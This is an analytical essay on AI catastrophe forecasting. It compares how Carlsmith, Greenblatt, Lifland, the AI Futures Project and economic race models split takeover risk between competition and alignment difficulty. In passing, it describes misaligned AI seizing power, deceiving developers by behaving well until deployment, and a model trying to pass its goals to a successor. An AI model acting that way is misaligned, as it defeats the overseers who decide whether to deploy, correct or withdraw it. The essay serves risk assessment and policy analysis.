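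Economic theorists disagree about whether danger makes competitors more patient. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the further ahead the firm gets, the more likely the disaster becomes. When the danger is high enough, the firms no longer race forever, because each has too much to lose. This would tend to lengthen S in the cases where T is long. In Tan's model, by contrast, the risk of catastrophe affects every competitor's calculation in the same way and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so a bigger catastrophe doesn't deter them.

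Shorter timelines can affect both quantities. If dangerous systems arrive sooner than expected, researchers will have had less time to work on alignment, so T may be longer, and governments will have had less time to agree on a common rule, so S may be shorter. It then makes little sense to ask what the estimate would be with the new slack and the old difficulty, since a single event changed both. Mei and Lin say that the averaging method works only if every hybrid case is meaningful, and they recommend combining inputs that can't change separately. A forecaster could treat faster progress as a third cause, alongside any unrelated changes in T and S. But three causes require eight estimates instead of four, and six of the eight are hypothetical.

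The model also assumes that a system is lethal until a certain day and safe from then on. In reality, a developer that completes eight months of a twelve-month programme may have removed most of the risk, or hardly any. T therefore depends on how safe the system has to be. The careful project in *Aligning adds time* needs only a better than 25% chance of success, and requiring 99% would presumably mean a longer wait. Waiting can also be risky if a developer is already using a dangerous system internally. In Gan's model, part of the danger accumulates with every month a capable model is in use, so a delay reduces risk only if safety research progresses fast enough to compensate.

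Luck also matters, because an unsafe launch may turn out fine. A forecaster who thinks that an unsafe launch leads to catastrophe only half the time should halve every estimate in the model. The middle forecaster's 30% and 60% become 15% and 30%, so the same news about the race changes their estimate by 15 percentage points instead of 30.

Some catastrophes don't depend on T. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks and that solving alignment removes only one of them. People could deliberately misuse an aligned system. They could also hand over more and more power to AI systems that each do what their users intend, until humans no longer control society. If such dangers add an independent 10% risk, the middle forecaster's estimate with 12 months of slack rises from 30% to 37%, and waiting longer for alignment would never bring it below 10%.

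### What a survey would have to ask

A survey that asks only for a total can't measure these beliefs. To measure them, a survey would have to specify an outcome, a period and a type of AI system, such as one that can do most of an AI company's research, and then ask each respondent the following questions.

1. What is the probability of the catastrophe?
2. What would it be if every developer able to build the system had to spend 1 month making it safe, and the least patient one launched as soon as the month was over? What if the period were 12 months, or ten years?
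3. How long will the least patient developer actually wait? Give a probability for each range of delays.
4. How would your answer to question 3 change if you learned that making the system safe takes less than a month? What if it takes more than a year?
5. If a developer launched the system without the necessary safety work, how likely would a catastrophe be?
6. If every developer did all the necessary safety work, how likely would a catastrophe be anyway?

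Question 2 should say that the waiting period comes from a law passed before anyone had tested the system. Otherwise, respondents who read that every company waited a year may infer that the tests found something alarming and raise their estimate of T.

In the simple model, the answers to question 2 are enough to reconstruct a respondent's beliefs about difficulty. The middle forecaster would answer 60%, 30% and 10%. The drop from 60% to 30% is the probability that alignment takes between one month and one year, the drop from 30% to 10% is the probability that it takes between one and ten years, and the remaining 10% is the probability that it takes longer. Questions 5 and 6 are necessary because some respondents' answers will also reflect luck or other kinds of catastrophe.

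Question 3 is then a check on the total. If the middle forecaster thinks 1 month and 12 months of slack are equally likely, their answer to question 1 should be 45%. An answer of 35% could mean that they expect developers to be more patient when alignment is harder, which their answers to question 4 should show, or that they haven't thought about how their answers fit together.

A survey could also ask about T directly. *Aligning adds time* is a useful precedent because Yudkowsky worded its central claim as a proposition people could vote on. He lists reasons a careful project would take longer than a reckless one, including extra components, longer testing and slower approval of changes. But the proposition covers only the typical case. A survey needs probabilities for the whole range of delays, because the chance of a very long one may account for most of a person's estimate. Yudkowsky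 also recalls an experiment in which students' forecasts for an average case were indistinguishable from their forecasts for the best case, and the actual results were usually slightly worse than their worst case.

Surveying the same people again would let the organisers split a change in an estimate between the race and alignment without asking anyone to remember what they used to think. In the example where the middle forecaster's estimate rose from 30% to 40%, the first survey would provide one hybrid case, their old estimate for a 1-month wait (60%), and the second would provide the other, their new estimate for a 12-month wait (20%). The organisers should work out the split for each person before summarising the group, because the median change due to the race and the median change due to alignment need not add up to the change in the median estimate.

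## Published estimates that treat competition separately

A few researchers have published estimates that answer parts of such a survey. Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps towards a catastrophe, which lets readers look for the steps where competition matters. Ryan Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about advanced AI, estimated the risk several times, each time assuming a different degree of caution and cooperation.

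### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some task that confers power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He called them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

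His argument has six premises. Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | What has to happen by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment | APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that are still "superficially attractive to deploy" | 40% |
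| Damage | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% |

The estimate is the product of the six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, so the rise could reflect more pessimism about alignment, more pessimism about developers, or an expectation that APS systems will arrive sooner.

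The alignment premise in a catastrophe estimate combines how hard it is to build an aligned system with whether anyone would want to deploy a misaligned one. The decision to deploy depends partly on how the system behaves, but also on who is choosing, what they know and what they stand to gain.

Carlsmith stresses that difficulty alone doesn't produce a disaster. He points out that if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Likewise, companies would struggle to sell house-cleaning robots that kept killing people's cats, so he is more worried about systems that seem to work.

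Carlsmith describes several ways such a system could attract developers. It might deceive them by behaving well until they deploy it. It might do well in tests and then meet situations that the tests didn't cover. Or developers might know about the risk and accept it, because most of the harm would fall on other people, because they are less cautious than their peers, or because of what he calls "dysfunctional competitive dynamics". Better alignment research would help with deception and gaps in testing, but would do less about developers who knowingly take the risk. Carlsmith gives a single probability for all of these cases, so readers can't subtract the effect of competition from his 40%.

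His appendix offers a clue about how much incentives matter. There he restates the argument with three premises instead of six, leaving out the one about incentives, and lowers the probability of the alignment premise from 40% to 35%. He explains that without strong incentives to build APS systems, a misaligned one is less likely to count as attractive. The two versions together imply a probability that he doesn't state. If x is the probability of the alignment premise without strong incentives, then

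35% = (80% × 40%) + (20% × x)

which makes x 15%. If Carlsmith rounded the 35% to the nearest five points, x could be anywhere from about 3% to 28%, but even the top of that range is well below 40%.

These incentives include much more than competition, however. Carlsmith describes a world where people want tables but can only make flammable ones. People there have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fireproof ones. A company with no rivals would have the same incentive. Carlsmith gives the incentives premise 80% mainly because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks.

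### Where competition enters his argument

Competition also affects the damage premise. Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to start using APS systems despite the risk, which would put "pressure on others to do the same, or get left behind". He is pessimistic about international coordination because of the world's record on climate change. But he thinks people will probably have smaller failures to learn from before a trillion-dollar one, and that companies and governments will have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale.

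Carlsmith discusses competition most fully where he considers why anyone would deploy a misaligned system. A developer who would have spent more time on safety if its position were secure may take more risk to keep up. Its rivals may respond by taking more risk themselves, which increases the pressure on the first developer, until everyone has become more reckless or dropped out. He adds that developers who spend less on alignment can spend more on capabilities, so even if careful developers refuse to cut corners, the least careful may end up with the most powerful systems. In the previous section's model, the least patient developer launches first. If Carlsmith is right, that developer's system may also be the most dangerous.

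But he doesn't think any of this is inevitable. Drug companies also benefit from being first to market, and they haven't raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulators, courts and customers have kept standards high enough. He says whether AI will resemble the drug industry in this respect is an empirical question.

Carlsmith also thinks that people would be tempted to use misaligned systems for reasons that have little to do with rivals. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees would design vaccines and cancer cures in exchange for food and entertainment, but would seize power if they could. During a pandemic, there would be strong pressure to let them design a vaccine. Some people would also use them to win elections or outdo competitors, and those who declined would lose. A rule that applied to everyone could remove this competitive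 pressure, but people would still want cures for dying relatives.

Two readers who accept all of Carlsmith's numbers can still disagree about how much of the risk comes from competition. One might guess that a common rule removing competition would lower the alignment premise from 40% to 20% and the damage premise from 65% to 40%, which would reduce the total from 5.1% to 1.6%. Another, who thinks that misaligned systems will mostly attract developers by deceiving them, might leave the alignment premise alone and lower the damage premise only to 60%, for a total of 4.7%. The first reader attributes more than two thirds of the original estimate to competition, and the second attributes less than a tenth.

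Carlsmith asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate had moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, so his later revision was just above a range he already moved within. He also warns that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so arguments with more premises tend to produce lower totals. A catastrophe could also happen even if some of his premises are false. He notes that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

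### Greenblatt's plans

Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* more directly describes the circumstances in which developers would work. It presents five situations in descending order of political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to do for safety.

In Plan A, countries cooperate closely and spread the transition to very capable AI over about ten years, investing heavily in safety throughout. In Plan B, the American government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for focused safety work. In Plan C, the government provides no such help, and the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety. It aims to hand work over to AI systems quickly, even if the arrangement is makeshift. In Plan D, there is little support from anyone in charge. A small team inside the company uses limited computing power to try to get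 useful research out of the AI systems and prepare for a handover that is at least plausibly safe. In Plan E, almost nobody is trying, so the priority is to create the political will for something better.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in Plan A and 75% in Plan E. Because Greenblatt gave both figures at the same time, the gap of 68 percentage points can't come from new evidence about alignment, as a change between two surveys could. Greenblatt resembles the previous section's middle forecaster, who thinks alignment is probably hard enough to go badly if developers neglect it but probably not so hard that ten years of serious work would fail.

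Competition does not explain the entire gap, though. Plans A, B and C differ mainly in how long developers can wait, which depends on their rivals. Plans D and E describe companies that are unwilling to do much even with the time they have. The earlier example of a company two years ahead that launches at once would fit Plan E. Greenblatt concludes that people should focus on making Plans C and D work, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies are critical to this. That advice makes most sense if much of the avoidable risk depends on choices that companies could make without a treaty.

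The conditions may also be evidence of difficulty, like the waiting periods in the previous section's survey. Governments are more likely to agree to a ten-year transition if something has frightened them, and a forecaster who accounts for this will estimate a higher risk for Plan A. The estimated difference in risk between the plans will then understate the benefit of getting the treaty.

### The plans in *AI 2040*

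In July 2026, Greenblatt and five co-authors published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a similar international slowdown and compares it with the alternatives. Co-author Eli Lifland estimated each plan's outcome in a supplement. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) reports Lifland's estimates and the range of odds that five of the authors, including Greenblatt and Lifland, gave for each plan happening. The takeover risk below is 100% minus Lifland's estimated chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI.

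| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Takeover risk | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and AI research becomes public | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US regulates its own companies | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
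| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety, without regulation | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at close to full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland's plan letters don't correspond exactly to those in Greenblatt's earlier post. Greenblatt gives 75% for Plan E, in which hardly anyone tries, while Lifland gives 75% for Plan D, in which companies race but still do some safety work. Lifland is also much less hopeful about Plan A, giving 28% compared with Greenblatt's 7%, although he assumes a shorter slowdown.

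The difference between Plans C and D shows why time alone can't account for these estimates. Plan C takes only about five weeks longer, yet Lifland's risk estimate is 15 percentage points lower. In the simple model, that would require a 15% chance that the necessary delay falls within those five weeks. More likely, Lifland expects the company in Plan C to use the whole period better, by giving safety research more people and computing power and by acting on its findings. The estimates are rough medians, so the exact gap is not precise, but how seriously a company takes safety still matters in addition to how much time it gains.

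According to Hamamoto, Plan B merges the staff, computing power and algorithms of the main American companies into one project under the president. This would end the race between American companies but make the one with China more hostile. Lifland puts the takeover risk at 50% under Plan B and 55% under Plan C+, which has neither the merger nor Plan B's sabotage. He gives both plans a 25% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 42% for Plan A. On these estimates, ending the race between American companies helps relatively little unless the US and China also stop racing.

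The scenario's version of Plan C shows what happens when a company's lead runs out. Talks with China fail because the two sides can't agree on inspections. The leading American company reluctantly pauses, its competitors catch up and China gets closer. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still outpace China, and development resumes. The scenario presents this plan as better than Plan D but still bad, because a few months is too little time for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

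One can combine Lifland's risks with the authors' odds to get a rough overall figure. Using the middle of each range and ignoring every plan outside the table, the calculation is

(9 × 28 + 11.5 × 50 + 16.5 × 55 + 15 × 60 + 37.5 × 75) ÷ 89.5 ≈ 61%

If Plan A were certain to happen, the risk would be 28% rather than 61%. On these estimates, a little over half the risk depends on which plan the world follows. But no author has endorsed the 61% figure, which combines one person's risk estimates with a blend of five people's odds for the plans and leaves out the possibility of an indefinite halt.

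### Pacing the United States alone

In August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for international work on ways to slow AI development, the AI Futures Project drafted proposals for what the American government could do alone. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives two estimates in a worked example, one with regulation and one without.

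The simplest proposals would limit what companies do with their computing power. For instance, a company might have to use at least 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. The most ambitious proposal would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the probability that each company's work over the coming period would cause a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. To stay below it, a company would need a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that its systems and procedures are safe enough.

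The example begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it surpasses top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. With safety cases, the risk falls to around 40% while the US stays ahead of China. AI Futures Project translates this into a risk limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three leading companies. It offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment.

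The 1% monthly limit can be checked by assuming that every company runs the same independent risk each month. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, so their combined risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The same calculation puts the full-speed risk at about 2.5% per company per month.

A monthly limit also lets the total risk grow as the dangerous period gets longer. The policy is meant to slow companies down, so that period would presumably last longer than 18 months. If it lasted 30 months and each company used its full 1% every month, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the average would have to fall to about 0.6% per company per month. As in Gan's model, delay helps only if safety improves fast enough in the meantime. AI Futures Project expects the early months to be less risky than the later ones, and would set the maximum higher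 than the average to allow for this.

The reduction from 75% to 40% includes more than the effect of competition. A limit on risk would also give companies reasons to take precautions that a careless company might neglect even without competitors, such as choosing designs whose reasoning people can follow, or withdrawing a model caught trying to pass its own goals to its successor. These measures reduce the risk by improving the work as well as by delaying it.

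The remaining 40% reflects competition as well as difficulty, because the example still includes a race with China. AI Futures Project suggests setting the limit at whatever the US could achieve by acting alone, then tightening it if China adopts similar rules and loosening it if China speeds up. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely, so the US could wait only about that long before losing its lead. An international agreement could provide years, potentially decades. A forecaster who believes that alignment takes three years would therefore include in the 40% the risk from having only one year, even though a treaty could remove that risk.

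The 40% is lower than Lifland's 55% for Plan C+, which also relies on American regulation. Lifland's figure is a median over good and bad versions of the policy, while the worked example seems to assume competent assessors and a government that listens to them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press assessors to find their systems safe, and that a badly run scheme could crowd out simpler rules that are harder to evade.

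A 40% risk is still extremely high, as the proposal admits. American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. People who compare conditional estimates can forget that the lower risk is still high, because it looks good beside the higher one. *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it* acknowledges that its author mistakenly came to think of a 10–20% chance of AI takeover as fairly low, partly because their own estimate used to be much higher.

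### An estimate with the race removed

An online forecaster built an expected-value model of a US–China race, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The model's inputs were meant to represent a typical reader, but the forecaster's own p(doom) was about 60%, mostly from scenarios with a race, and about 45% assuming no race.

The forecaster also explained why so much risk would remain without a race. Developers could then use fairly obvious safety measures, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable and using AI to study how models work internally, and these would deal with the easier versions of the problem. In the remaining cases, those measures don't work and alignment is "genuinely hard". In the earlier model's terms, this forecaster gives a substantial probability to delays so long that ending the race wouldn't provide enough time.

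The forecaster thinks a race adds more than 15 points of risk, because the 60% is already an average over worlds with and without one. If the chance of a race is 80%, the risk in a race must be about 64%, since 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 45 is roughly 60. That is 19 points above the 45% risk without a race. If the chance of a race is only 50%, the risk in a race must be 75%, which is 30 points higher than without one.

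"No race" can also mean different things. One commenter thought the model assumed that China was certain to develop transformative AI first if the US didn't race, and objected that China might well slow down too. The forecaster agreed that intermediate possibilities exist, including one in which the US slows down but remains more likely than not to finish first. The effect on the risk could differ depending on whether the US chose to stop, China chose to follow, or a treaty bound both. Readers can't tell from a single figure for a world without a race which of these the forecaster had in mind.

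### How much depends on competition

The table compares the estimates that vary the circumstances while keeping the forecaster the same.

| Estimate | Highest risk | Lowest risk | Difference | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 75%, with almost no safety effort | 7%, with ten years of international cooperation | 68 points | Cooperation, time and effort |
| Lifland, as reported by Hamamoto | 75%, in a race at close to full speed | 28%, with a verified slowdown | 47 points | Cooperation, time and effort |
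| AI Futures Project's worked example | 75%, at full speed | 40%, with safety cases | 35 points | American regulation, while China still competes |
| Forecaster with the US–China model | 60%, on average | 45%, without a race | 15 points | The race alone |

The differences get smaller as fewer things change. In Greenblatt's best case, people fix almost everything they could, whereas the last forecaster removes only the race. It is therefore impossible to tell from the table whether Greenblatt is more optimistic about alignment or just considered more favorable circumstances.

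The three 75% figures also don't independently confirm one another. Greenblatt and Lifland co-wrote *AI 2040*, and the worked example comes from the organisation that published it. People who have discussed these questions together for years can easily share a mistake.

Carlsmith's 5% is lower than the other estimates partly because it includes a 35% chance that nobody would be able to build APS systems by 2070, while the others mostly assume that such systems arrive. Dividing his total by 0.65 to make the same assumption raises it to about 8%, which is still well below the others, except for Greenblatt's Plan A.

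Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a collection of published figures, warns that the outcomes being estimated also differ. Even "irreversible AI takeover" can mean several things. AI Futures Project notes that one could date it from when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, or from the death of more than a billion people. The world could reach the first point without reaching the second, so a forecaster could reasonably give the first a higher probability.

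Averaging the estimates would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning. The average of Greenblatt's 7% and Lifland's 28% for their respective Plans A is 17.5%, which applies to neither a ten-year transition nor a six-year one. Adding Carlsmith's 5% would mix in an estimate that already covers many policies and the possibility that the technology never arrives.

The large surveys don't estimate the risk from competition separately. AI Impacts asked researchers only for the total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel compared slow and rapid AI progress, but the pace of progress can affect both competition and the difficulty of making AI safe.

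Comparing one person's estimates with each other is more useful than comparing different people's estimates, because the person presumably has the same outcome in mind each time and any general pessimism or optimism partly cancels out. Such comparisons can still be biased. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, and people who favour a policy may overestimate how much it would help. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D.

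## Models of a race with difficulty held fixed

Unlike Lifland's estimates, a mathematical model can isolate the effect of competition. A modeler can hold the difficulty of safety fixed, change the number of competitors or the value of winning, and calculate how the risk changes. The results depend entirely on the assumptions, but they show which assumptions matter most.

### A single choice between safety and speed

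Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI system. A journal published the model in 2016, and economists still build on it. Each team has a fixed capability c, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets as the speed that its talent, money and other resources would allow if it took no precautions. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow it down, so its score is

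score = c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its system is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions do not affect whether that system is safe.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

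Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the strongest team is ahead of the second by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will stay behind as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without losing the race. This is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity e.

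For example, if the two strongest teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and enmity is 0.5, the lead is 0.3. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. The second team can't gain by lowering its own safety level to overtake the leader. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, to the second team, while overtaking is worth slightly less because it requires a safety level just below 0.3.

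If the second team's capability rises to 0.8, the lead falls to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk doubles to 80%, even though the difficulty of taking precautions has not changed.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is small, a team can gain more by skipping precautions than by being good at AI research. When µ is large, skill decides most races. With n teams who know each other's capabilities, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), so if µ is no larger than e, the average risk is

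1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

More teams mean a smaller average lead and a higher risk. More enmity also raises the risk, because the second team is more willing to gamble.

If a team knows nobody's capability, including its own, it can no longer cut its precautions by just enough to beat a particular rival. Lowering its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But there is a 1/n chance that it would have won anyway, in which case the cut only adds ε of risk. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en). A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. Both values of s are capped at 1.

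With an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 6 | 5 teams, µ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. The other two rows switch order in safety as skill becomes more important. When teams know only their own capabilities and µ is 6, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five is rarely weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever another team is close behind, which is more likely with five teams.

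Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust would usually reduce the danger. Their finding about information is less reliable as practical advice, because each team in the model chooses once and can't react to what the others do. Knowledge of a rival therefore helps a team race but never helps it cooperate. They acknowledge that secrecy could make agreements harder to reach.

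### Safety at a known price

In this model, any team can eliminate its risk by giving up one point of score for complete safety (s = 1). If a common rule required s = 1, the most capable team would still win and the risk would be zero. The model therefore assumes, rather than shows, that all of the risk comes from competition.

To add alignment difficulty to the model, suppose that even a team that takes every precaution succeeds only 70% of the time. Both of the second team's options become 30% less valuable, so its decision doesn't change, and the leader in the earlier example still chooses a safety level of 0.6. The risk is now 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%. A rule requiring every precaution would reduce it to 30%, so competition accounts for 28 percentage points of the risk and difficulty for the other 30.

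### Gan's model of a race over time

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats safety as something that companies learn over time. His preprint, dated November 2026, models three companies during a takeoff period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain.

Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Computing power doubles every six months. Safety research always gets 5%, and the company chooses a constant share for capability research. In the race this share is 50%, which leaves 45% for customers.

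Capability research speeds up as models become able to help with it. By the end of the period, the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. But quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace. At a 50% share the period lasts 18 months, and the second half of the climb in capability takes only the last three. For any other share, Gan's equations reduce to

2^(months/12) = 1 + √(50% ÷ research share) × (2^1.5 − 1)

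If a company halves its research share to 25%, the period lasts 22.1 months. The delay is fairly short because a slower company reaches each later stage with more computing power.

Safety knowledge grows by 0.086 units a month. Each unit divides the danger at every later stage by about 2.7, so a year of safety research reduces that danger to roughly 36% of what it would have been.

The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. It has two parts:

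hazard = (danger of having the current model + danger of the next advance × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)

The first part grows with every month that a capable model is in use, and the second grows with every gain in capability. The total hazard over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the race, H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%. Three quarters of the hazard falls in roughly the last three months.

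At the racing speed, one more month of delay reduces H by about 0.108 through extra safety knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure to dangerous models. The net reduction, which Gan calls the value of a month, is about 0.083, or 8.3% a month in his units. It would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

### Why each company hurries

The companies also compete for commercial leadership. The winner gets half of the industry's final value, and all the companies share the other half equally. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance, compared with one third if all three are level. A catastrophe at any company leaves all of them with nothing.

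A company decides how fast to go by comparing the gain from arriving a month earlier with the hazard it would add. Let N be the number of companies, V the value of a month, and r the monthly discount rate, which measures how much companies prefer to get money sooner. Let π be the prize's share of the industry's value, and let κ measure how much arriving early helps a company win.

If only one of the N companies speeds up, the total hazard rises by V/N. The company gains r by being paid sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N from its better odds of winning the prize. It stops speeding up when the hazard equals the gain:

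V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's main result for racing companies:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle because a company accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the hazard by at least this amount. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, a κ of 7.5% and a π of one half, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

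Under a common rule, every company uses the same research share. If they all speed up together, the hazard rises by the full V and no company's odds of winning improve. Companies that chose the rule to maximise their joint profits would set V = r, which gives a hurdle of 0.25% a month, about one thirty-third of the racing hurdle.

The difference comes from the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. The externality arises because a company that speeds up also endangers its rivals' value but considers only its own loss. It would exist even if there were no prize for arriving first.

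Gan removes the forces one at a time. The length in the second row comes from the formula for the takeoff period.

| | Hurdle per month | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
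| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Moving from the race to the common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. If the contest is removed first, its removal lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it by the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the total. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

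The order matters so much because the forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates will accept three times as much risk for the prize. Once it counts all the hazard, the part of its hurdle that comes from the contest falls from 7.5% to 2.5%.

Alignment difficulty is the same in every row, so it is neither of the two forces. For someone who accepts the model, competition adds 69 of the 75 points. The 91% and 39% only divide those points between two ways competition does harm. The last 6 points don't measure difficulty alone, since a regulator who cared about more than the companies' profits would make them wait longer.

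Risk is also higher with more competitors. Two companies use 11% of their computing power for capability research, and the risk is 53%. Four or five companies put all the computing power they don't use for safety into capability research, and the risk is 81%. Gan divides the hazard among the companies so that a new competitor doesn't add danger merely by existing, but each company still has more rivals from whom it could take the prize.

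### A lower starting risk

Gan repeats the calculation for readers who think that racing at full speed carries a 25% risk.

| | Race at 75% | Race at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the contest | 12% | About 10% |
| Risk without the hazard externality | 33% | About 8% |
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the reduction, if it disappears first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, if it disappears second | 39% | 20% |
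| Average | 65% | 44% |

The contest matters less in the second column because of how Gan sets its strength. He assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then works out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. At a 25% risk, the value of a month at that speed is 1.7%. Discounting and the hazard externality already account for 0.75%, so the contest has to add only about one percentage point.

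At a starting risk of 15%, the contest's share is 35% even if the contest disappears first, and at a starting risk of about 11.8% its share reaches zero. Below that, discounting and the hazard externality would make companies race faster than Gan assumes even without a prize. The model therefore can't divide up a starting risk of 10%, the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey. The survey's 10% isn't directly comparable, because it covers every way the future might go, while Gan's starting risk assumes a takeoff at full speed and should be higher.

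### Better safety research makes companies faster

In the simple model of required delay and slack, a forecaster could become more optimistic about alignment without changing their view of the race. Gan's model links the two, because companies become less willing to wait as safety research becomes more productive. Less danger remains, so another month of delay would remove less of it.

If each month of safety research produces 25% more knowledge, the risk at the original speed falls from 75% to 63%. But companies respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Their response cancels about a quarter of the improvement. Across the productivity gains Gan tests, up to a doubling, it cancels between 26% and 34%. Doubling productivity still greatly reduces the racing risk, to 44%, although the risk would have been 32% if the companies had kept to their original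 speed.

Extra resources for safety have a similar effect. If every company must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing companies use all the rest for capability research, and the risk falls to 54%. If they also followed a common rule on research, the risk would be 4%. Gan concludes that safety audits such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026 could reduce the risk but would not slow the race.

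The model omits service revenue, which Gan lists as one of its limits. Companies in the model can therefore move computing power from customers to research without giving up revenue they care about. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably find it harder to speed up.

### One company's restraint

A common rule has to bind every company, because each would gain by breaking a voluntary promise. At the coordinated speed, an extra month of delay is worth 0.25%, far below the racing hurdle of 8.3%.

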